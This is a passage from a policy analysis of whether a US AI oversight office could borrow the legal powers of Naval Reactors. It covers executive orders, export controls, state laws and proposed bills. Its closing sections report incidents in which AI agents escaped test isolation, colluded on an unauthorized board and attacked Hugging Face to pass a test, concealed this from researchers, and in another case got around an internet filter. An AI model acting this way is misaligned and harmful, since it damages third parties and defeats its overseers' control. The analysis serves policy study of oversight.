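Even while in force, the order gave the government little more than information. A company had to report a bad test result, but the Commerce Department could not order another test or stop the release. Section 705 remained in force after Trump revoked the order, so a later President could restore the reporting requirement as quickly as Trump ended it.

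### Emergency economic powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI lists the act among the more promising powers, and it would apply well to transactions with foreign customers and investors. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed using it to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The act is poorly suited to cases where an American company trains a model at home for American users.

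In February 2026, the Supreme Court read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act narrowly, holding that it does not authorize tariffs. A President who used the act to license AI training should therefore expect to be sued, and would also have to renew the emergency every year.

Export controls have a stronger legal basis, because Congress gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over them. The department's list covers more than 3,000 items that need a license for export to some or all foreign destinations, including the advanced chips that Chinese companies want for AI. The department can change the list quickly, since the law exempts these rules from the usual public comment requirement.

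Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled software to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export. If the department listed a model's weights, the developer might therefore need a license before some of its own engineers could work with them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply.

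The rules generally do not cover software or data that a company has published, so they would not stop a developer from releasing a model publicly. They also require Americans to get a license before giving any support to foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, and the department can notify a company by letter that a particular act requires a license. Such a letter is the closest equivalent in current law to the director's written instruction to a laboratory, but it can cover only exports and a few military uses.

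The institute ranks the Atomic Energy Act, one of the director's main sources of authority, among its less promising candidates. The act's licensing rules apply to reactors and nuclear material, so the act would probably affect an AI company only if its model disclosed nuclear secrets.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes the announcement at length. The force is to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in "Super Intelligence" and the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

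Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders named in the post are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, whose memo supported the case against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

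Trump's post does not mention a staff, a budget or any authority over companies. Executive Order 14434, which he signed five days earlier, tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, an opinion article in Mint, quotes Clayton's duty to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". That phrase is not in Trump's post, so the Super Intelligence Force may have a fuller written charter.

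The force must first report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role, within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other failures involving AI, a pressing question since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its recommendations are to include better use of the government's existing powers. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the force as a regulator.

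Some of its leaders have legal powers, but only through their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and sue them for deceptive practices, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can dismiss him at will. Michael's department buys AI. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies, which mostly work abroad and have no power to license a company or inspect its models.

This makes the force an interagency committee, the arrangement that Reagan's 1982 order avoided for naval reactors. Clayton holds no second appointment at the Commerce Department or the Department of War. To get test results from a company, he has to persuade an official who can demand them or ask the President to give the order. Trump could also replace him or dissolve the force with another post.

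Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department created in a memorandum of October 13 and announced on November 5. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When it asks, prosecutors are to notify it before they open such a case, bring charges or settle. It may make enforcement more consistent, but a memorandum cannot make legal conduct illegal.

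### The White House Accord and other voluntary commitments

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

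Company representatives have since met administration officials to discuss next steps. They agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026. The White House expects the committee, which will judge whether companies are keeping to the accord, to meet by January 31, 2027.

The accord, which Trump called morally binding, has no legal force. The companies hire the auditors themselves and would break no law by dismissing them. The Federal Trade Commission might have a case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it, because false claims to consumers can be a deceptive practice. Such a case would address the false claim rather than the safety of the company's model.

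The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, also works by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, giving it access to new models before and after release. The center can share its findings with a company but cannot delay a release.

In September 2026 both companies went further and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators would have some of the daily access that Naval Reactors' representatives have at the shipyards. But they could stay only as long as the company allowed it, whereas the representatives report to a director who can refuse to let a reactor start.

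### State laws and a federal bill

Some states have made part of this compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within fifteen days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

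New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. That office will have a statutory basis, which Clayton's force lacks. Both states leave developers to write their own safety plans and then hold them to those plans, but neither will approve models before release or direct a company's engineers.

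The federal government could still displace state AI laws. The Justice Department's new task force has taken over an earlier one, created in January 2026 to challenge those laws in court. Courts can strike down state statutes and Congress can override them, but an executive order cannot cancel them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

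The bill would create the first federal power to keep an AI model off the market until its developer had submitted to government testing. The Secretary of Energy would run the testing program, which would last seven years unless Congress extended it. The bill does not provide for a director with a fixed term or a second appointment in another department. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

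## Which of these legal features an AI oversight office would need

Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test AI models that private companies design and own. Naval Reactors does more than testing, because its director also tells the laboratories what to work on. A few writers have proposed AI oversight closer to that of Naval Reactors, and two naval officers based their proposal on Rickover's office.

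### Proposals

In War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, Connor McLemore, a Navy flier, and Eric Jimenez, a nuclear submariner, complained that nobody in the Navy was responsible for getting AI weapons to the fleet. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to give one officer authority over a new program's structure, training and choice of people. That officer would need military experience and a technical background in AI. Rickover also had authority from outside the Navy, through his post at the AEC. They thought a signed memorandum with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had recently created, could give the new officer similar authority.

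A memorandum would have been a weak substitute for Rickover's AEC post, which came with the laboratory contracts and most of the money. McLemore and Jimenez also wanted AI weapons sooner, but an AI oversight office would sometimes have to stop work.

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a hypothetical single project, controlled by the US government, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize development this way. Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. Before each stage, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that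 the next step is safe. Any technical employee could halt a training run, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

She does not mention Naval Reactors. She models the board on the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, neither of which Congress allows to oversee naval reactors.

The government could also control private developers without owning them. Some researchers expect this control to increase gradually, a process they call "soft nationalization". The government might start by monitoring a company's daily work, then vet its customers or limit its computing power, and take the company over only as a last resort.

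Most of the 2026 proposals are for regulators of private companies. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Google plan based on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of offering them in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants only the government to impose binding consequences. It also wants confidential quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their own AI research.

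Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version would also halt advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

### The case against

The nuclear industry offers a rival model. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect one another's plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, proposes the same for AI. It argues that the best experts work for the companies and that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than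 no review.

The writer concedes that few AI companies will lend their key engineers to inspect rivals. A bigger difficulty is that, by the article's account, companies accept self-regulation partly because they fear the government will otherwise step in, and the writer doubts that Washington can still make that threat credible. An AI version of the institute would therefore work best with a strong public office behind it, as the nuclear institute has the NRC.

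Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) objects to government control itself. The libertarian magazine sees the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning about how officials would use that control. It wants developers to train models to behave ethically, and it thinks a moratorium would give rival countries an advantage.

There are also doubts about the comparison with reactors. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, which favors learning from the nuclear industry, notes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms and that nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights. This is a serious problem for any office trying to track copies of a finished model, but a smaller one for overseeing the training of the largest models, which takes place in big data centers.

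### Removing the features one at a time

One test of whether a feature matters is whether the director could still get Fluor or Electric Boat to do what he wants if Naval Reactors lost only that feature. Part of the answer is in the program's history, because Naval Reactors ran for decades without several of these features.

#### One head for two departments

If the Navy and the Department of Energy had separate heads for reactor work, the Department of Energy could still instruct Bettis through its contract, and the Navy could still reject a bad weld at Electric Boat. But the two departments would have to negotiate before a new valve went into a ship.

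Two posts are not enough either. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* gives the example of zirconium, the metal that encloses reactor fuel. Rickover already held both posts in 1949, but the AEC had decided to buy zirconium through another of its divisions, and the manufacturers were slow to increase production. In 1950 he got permission to have Bettis make the metal, with help from the Bureau of Mines. He asked companies to bid only after Bettis had made the process work on a large scale. Yang admires Rickover and favors an active industrial policy, and another manager might also have solved the problem in the second year. Still, Rickover's two posts gave him little power over manufacturers whose contracts he did not run.

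For AI, the equivalent would be one person holding posts at both the Commerce Department, which controls exports, and the Defense Department, which buys models. The President could arrange this by order. If Congress gave one office all the powers it needed, a second post would add little.

#### Protection by statute

Naval Reactors controlled its contractors for 35 years before Congress protected its charter, although Rickover had powerful friends in Congress for most of that time. Without the statute, Naval Reactors would keep day-to-day control, but the shipbuilders could lobby the White House to change the rules.

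An AI office's authority would be less secure. President Biden's reporting rules lasted less than fifteen months, and the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force for only 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan complains that the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. A developer that dislikes a rule made by executive order can wait in the hope that the next President will revoke it.

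#### The eight-year term

Contractors obeyed both Rickover, who had no fixed term, and Richardson, who served only three years. The eight-year term helps mainly because a contractor cannot hope to outlast the director.

The engineering argument for giving the director a long term does not apply well to AI. Reactors take about five years to build, but leading AI models stay ahead of their competitors for only a few months, so an AI director would soon see the results of a decision. Technical knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI. A five-year term, long enough to extend past a presidential election, would probably be enough.

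#### The technical qualification

Fluor would still be legally bound to obey a director who knew nothing about reactors, but his instructions would be much less useful, and the company's engineers would soon be making the real decisions. An AI office needs a requirement for technical expertise that applies to its staff as much as to its head.

The rule would be hard to write. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine learning publications as proof that someone can judge catastrophic risks, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety concepts. The people who have trained the largest models mostly learned to do it at the companies the office would oversee, and many hold shares in them, so the law should also require the director and senior staff to give up those interests. Pay would be a problem too. The Institute for Law & AI points to a section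 of the Defense Production Act that lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service at higher salaries, which would help as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

#### Scope from research to disposal

If the director could only approve finished ships, he would be a licensing official like those at the NRC and would lose much of his control over the laboratories. He could refuse to let a reactor start, but he could not order another test at Bettis years earlier, when the design was easier to change.

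AI companies also take risks long before they release a model, when they test it, use it for their own research and let it run software. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for rules that cover all of a developer's activities, including how it protects its algorithms and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would suit an AI oversight office with that scope. They come before training, after the main part of training, before the company uses a model internally, and whenever it gives a model access to new systems.

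Disposal has no good equivalent for AI, because a company can delete its own copies of a model but cannot recall weights it has published.

#### Access to contractors' staff

Without access to the laboratories' engineers, the director would know only what their managers chose to report. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* describes the project officers whom Rickover sent to live near contractors' sites and report to him alone. He told one not to dine with the contractor's people or even let their dogs become friendly.

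An AI office would need people inside the companies with the right to question engineers and read the records of what models do during tests. The companies' current pledges on outside evaluators would have to become legal duties or contract terms.

The office should also give employees who speak up more protection than Naval Reactors does, because Congress left the naval program's contractors out of the main nuclear whistleblower law. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process the NRC uses for technical dissent, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection. For an AI project, she would add a representative who could present the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

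#### Self-set standards

If the NRC wrote the safety standards for naval reactors, the program would move more slowly and lose some freedom to change its decisions, but contractors such as Fluor would still have to follow the director's instructions, including any stricter than those standards.

The main objection to Naval Reactors, that it sets the standards for its own work, would not apply to an AI office that built no models. Such an office would need legal power to write binding rules and revise them quickly, because the tests for dangerous abilities are still immature. If the government built models itself, the objection would apply. To address it, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who estimate the risk from those who decide what to do about it. This goes further than a 1983 National Research Council report, which recommended a clear distinction between the two jobs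 but not separate staffs.

#### Exemption from other regulators

An NRC inspector at Bettis would take time from the program, and Fluor might sometimes cite the inspector's opinion against the director's, but Fluor would still be bound by its contract.

The AI equivalent would be a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in November one of the bill's sponsors, Trahan, circulated a summary that would instead let stricter state laws stand. An AI office could work alongside state regulators, and it would have no safety record yet to justify an exemption. Congress passed several of the naval exemptions after the program had run reactors safely for decades.

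### What the order takes for granted

The 1982 order does not mention the four conditions that do most to make contractors obey.

The government owns Naval Reactors' laboratories and the information in them. If Fluor owned Bettis, the Energy Department could not replace it in three months, and the director's position there would resemble his position at Newport News. He could still withhold fuel and approval, but he would have to bargain over everything else. AI companies own their models and own or rent their data centers, and no law makes their research secret from birth as the Atomic Energy Act does for reactor designs. The nearest substitute would be a government computing center where a contractor trained models that belonged to the public.

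Reimbursement removes the laboratories' main reason to resist extra tests, but an AI company that sells to the public would still have a strong reason to. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, explains that developers recover much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. The government could pay for the tests it orders, but it could hardly pay for all the lost sales. An office without reimbursed contracts would need heavy penalties to make companies comply.

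Rickover learned the value of being the only buyer before he worked on reactors, when he ran the Navy's electrical section during the Second World War. According to Yang, he used the Navy's buying power to make manufacturers follow its designs and lend it their best engineers for free. Fluor's naval subsidiary works only for Naval Reactors. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department because it had plenty of other customers. The government could not plausibly buy enough to change that, but a law could require companies to get the AI oversight office's approval before selling a model in the United States, which would give the office similar leverage.

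The director also needs regular appropriations to keep the laboratories open. An oversight office would be cheaper to run, since it would mostly need staff and computing for tests. Public ownership would cost far more. Hyperdimensional mentions data centers costing $100 billion, about forty times the administration's 2027 request for Naval Reactors' Energy Department budget.

### Copying the order without the powers behind it

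Reagan's order told two Secretaries to assign powers that their departments already had. If a President signed the same order for artificial intelligence, the new director would have no laboratory to supervise, because neither department owns one that builds the leading models. A company could ignore the director's technical instructions unless it had agreed to follow them. Anthropic, for example, kept its two restrictions even after the Defense Department excluded it from defense business.

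An order would therefore give the government no new power over an unwilling company, but it could still help. The government already has a few powers that don't require a company's consent, such as demanding information under the Defense Production Act and refusing export licenses. One director could use these powers better than several officials could.

Hastings-Woodhouse raises the more drastic possibility that the same act might let the government claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

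An AI oversight office would first need its own version of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives Naval Reactors its power over people who never signed a contract. Without such a law, a copy of the 1982 executive order would do little for the office. Copying the sentence that Congress passed in 1984 would not help, because it only kept the order in force.

The chances of such a law are hard to judge. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters seem to want action on AI but that nobody yet knows what form it will take. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. President Trump could also veto a bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

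In the table, "needed" means that an AI office could not control an unwilling developer without the feature or a close substitute.

| Feature | What it does for Naval Reactors | For an AI office | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head for two departments | Lets one official act for both | Helpful while several departments hold the powers | Order |
| Protection by statute | Stops a President from revoking the charter | Needed, together with new powers | Statute |
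| Eight-year term | Lets the director outlast a contractor's resistance | Helpful; five years would probably do | Order or statute |
| Technical qualification | Lets the director judge engineers' answers | Needed, for the staff as well | Order or statute, plus money for salaries |
| Scope from research to disposal | Covers work long before a ship is finished | Needed, from training onward | Statute |
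| Access to contractors' staff | Gives the director information that managers might leave out | Needed, with access to test records | Statute or contract |
| Self-set standards | Lets the director change rules quickly | Power to write rules needed; self-regulation not | Statute |
| Exemption from other regulators | Saves time and prevents conflicting instructions | Merely helpful | Statute |
| Public ownership of plant and information | Lets the government replace the operator | Needed to direct daily work, but not to order a stop | Purchase, plus a secrecy statute |
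| Reimbursed contracts | Removes the company's reason to resist costly instructions | Helpful; penalties can partly replace them | Contract |
| Single buyer | Leaves the company with no other customer | Needed, unless approval is a condition of sale | Statute, since purchase would not be enough |
| Steady appropriations | Pays the laboratories and the staff | Needed, though far less money without public ownership | Annual statute |

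### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test that prompted its models to look for advanced ways of breaking into computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, the agents were trying to pass a test they expected to fail, and none alerted a researcher. OpenAI did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

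The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. On August 18, it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. In *Path to Astra*, a September statement, the company reported that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

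On September 20 an agent in another training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a much wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. In each case OpenAI alone decided when to stop, and no law gave anyone else a say over when it could restart.

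#### An office created by order

If a director with posts in the Commerce and Defense Departments had been in place since January, he might have required OpenAI to report its plans for dangerous tests, as Biden's order had required reports on testing. He would then have known that the test existed, but not what the agents were doing. After July 20 he could have demanded the records, threatened to exclude OpenAI from defense work and asked the Justice Department to investigate the break-in. He could not have ordered OpenAI to stop training, and OpenAI would not have needed his approval for the restart on August 28.

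Clayton's Super Intelligence Force had a similar problem in October, after Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. He did not name a law requiring the company to obey. Mandatory reporting of such incidents was still under consideration, and Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any enforcement.

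#### A statutory office with contracts

Suppose Congress had created an office that could stop dangerous work until it approved a restart. A company would have to sign a contract with the office to train models above a certain size. The contract would require the company to admit resident evaluators, keep detailed records of tests and follow safety instructions. As at the laboratories, the company could dispute an instruction but would have to comply in the meantime.

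The office could have ordered OpenAI to stop on July 20 or earlier. Whether it would have known earlier depends on the records, because OpenAI's own staff had missed the attack and a resident evaluator might have too. The office would have made the clearest difference at the restart, because OpenAI would have had to explain its new safeguards to someone outside the company before August 28. Nobody can know whether that person would have spotted the weakness in the internet filter.

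An AI oversight office's authority would depend heavily on the wording of its statute. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had fifteen days to report.

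The bill sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so defiance would make no financial sense. A much larger company might still consider defying an order.

#### Public ownership with a contractor as operator

Suppose finally that the government owned the computing center and the models, and OpenAI ran them for a fee, as Fluor runs Bettis. The director could have stopped the test with a written instruction and approved the restart himself. OpenAI would have lost nothing by waiting. Hastings-Woodhouse would also disconnect the most important data centers from outside networks, which would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face if it had worked. (OpenAI thought its test was isolated too.)

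Public ownership would not have made the agents behave better. The director's own office might have ordered the test, and it would then have had to investigate itself, as Naval Reactors did after the cheating at Charleston. An independent board should therefore decide whether to approve the restart. The public would also have owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a private company, which could have asked the government to pay for the damage.

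Even this arrangement would have controlled only one developer. Anthropic's agents were also causing incidents during the same months, so the government would have had to buy several companies or forbid the others from training large models.

A statutory office with contracts would be enough to stop a company and decide when it may restart. Public ownership would add power over what the company builds next, which an oversight office may not need.

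### Meeting the objections

Many critics fear concentrated power more than they fear AI. An office that could order a company to add safeguards might also order it to remove them, and the Defense Department has already tried to get Anthropic to do that. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the office require safeguards or a pause but not weaken a model's restrictions. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others, though she admits the line is not always clear. A few companies already hold a great deal of power over AI, and whether government or company power looks like the worse risk will depend partly on how much a person trusts the administration in office.

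The opposite fear is capture, in which the companies come to control the office. Naval Reactors avoids it by training its own engineers and keeping many of them for whole careers. An AI office would have to hire from the companies at first, and its staff could earn far more by going back. Rickover's rule about dinners would not be enough, so the office would have to rotate its resident evaluators between companies and bar them from working for a company they had recently overseen. The Los Angeles Times writer thinks enough good engineers are worried about AI to staff a serious system of review, if the pay is good. That seems plausible for a few hundred people but less so for thousands.

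Naval Reactors' reactors have one user, and its director helps to choose and train the people who operate them. But an AI company may have millions of users, too many for any office to approve individually. An AI oversight office would have to concentrate on the model and on what the company does with it before release, and leave hospitals, banks and other users to their existing regulators. Strict deadlines would also limit the harm from delays. Under Google's plan, for example, a review would take no more than thirty days.

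Having many rival firms makes the office's work harder, but it is also a reason to create the office. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor that does not. An office that could impose the same conditions on all American developers would reduce that risk, though it would have no power over foreign developers. Its evaluators would learn trade secrets from several rivals, so the law would have to punish leaks as severely as the Atomic Energy Act does.

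Companies would go to court, and some would argue that a model's code is speech, so requiring permission to publish it violates the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about encryption software, but it later withdrew the opinion. The government's best precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after others published the information. Control over training and internal tests would be easier to defend than control over publication, because it regulates a company's conduct rather than its speech.

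The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organizers onto farms without the owners' consent, but it said the government may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets are property, but that a company has no takings claim if it submits them to get a product approved, knowing how the government may use them. Both decisions favor an office that inspects companies in return for permission to train or sell. If the government took over a company's models and data centers, it would have to pay what they are worth.
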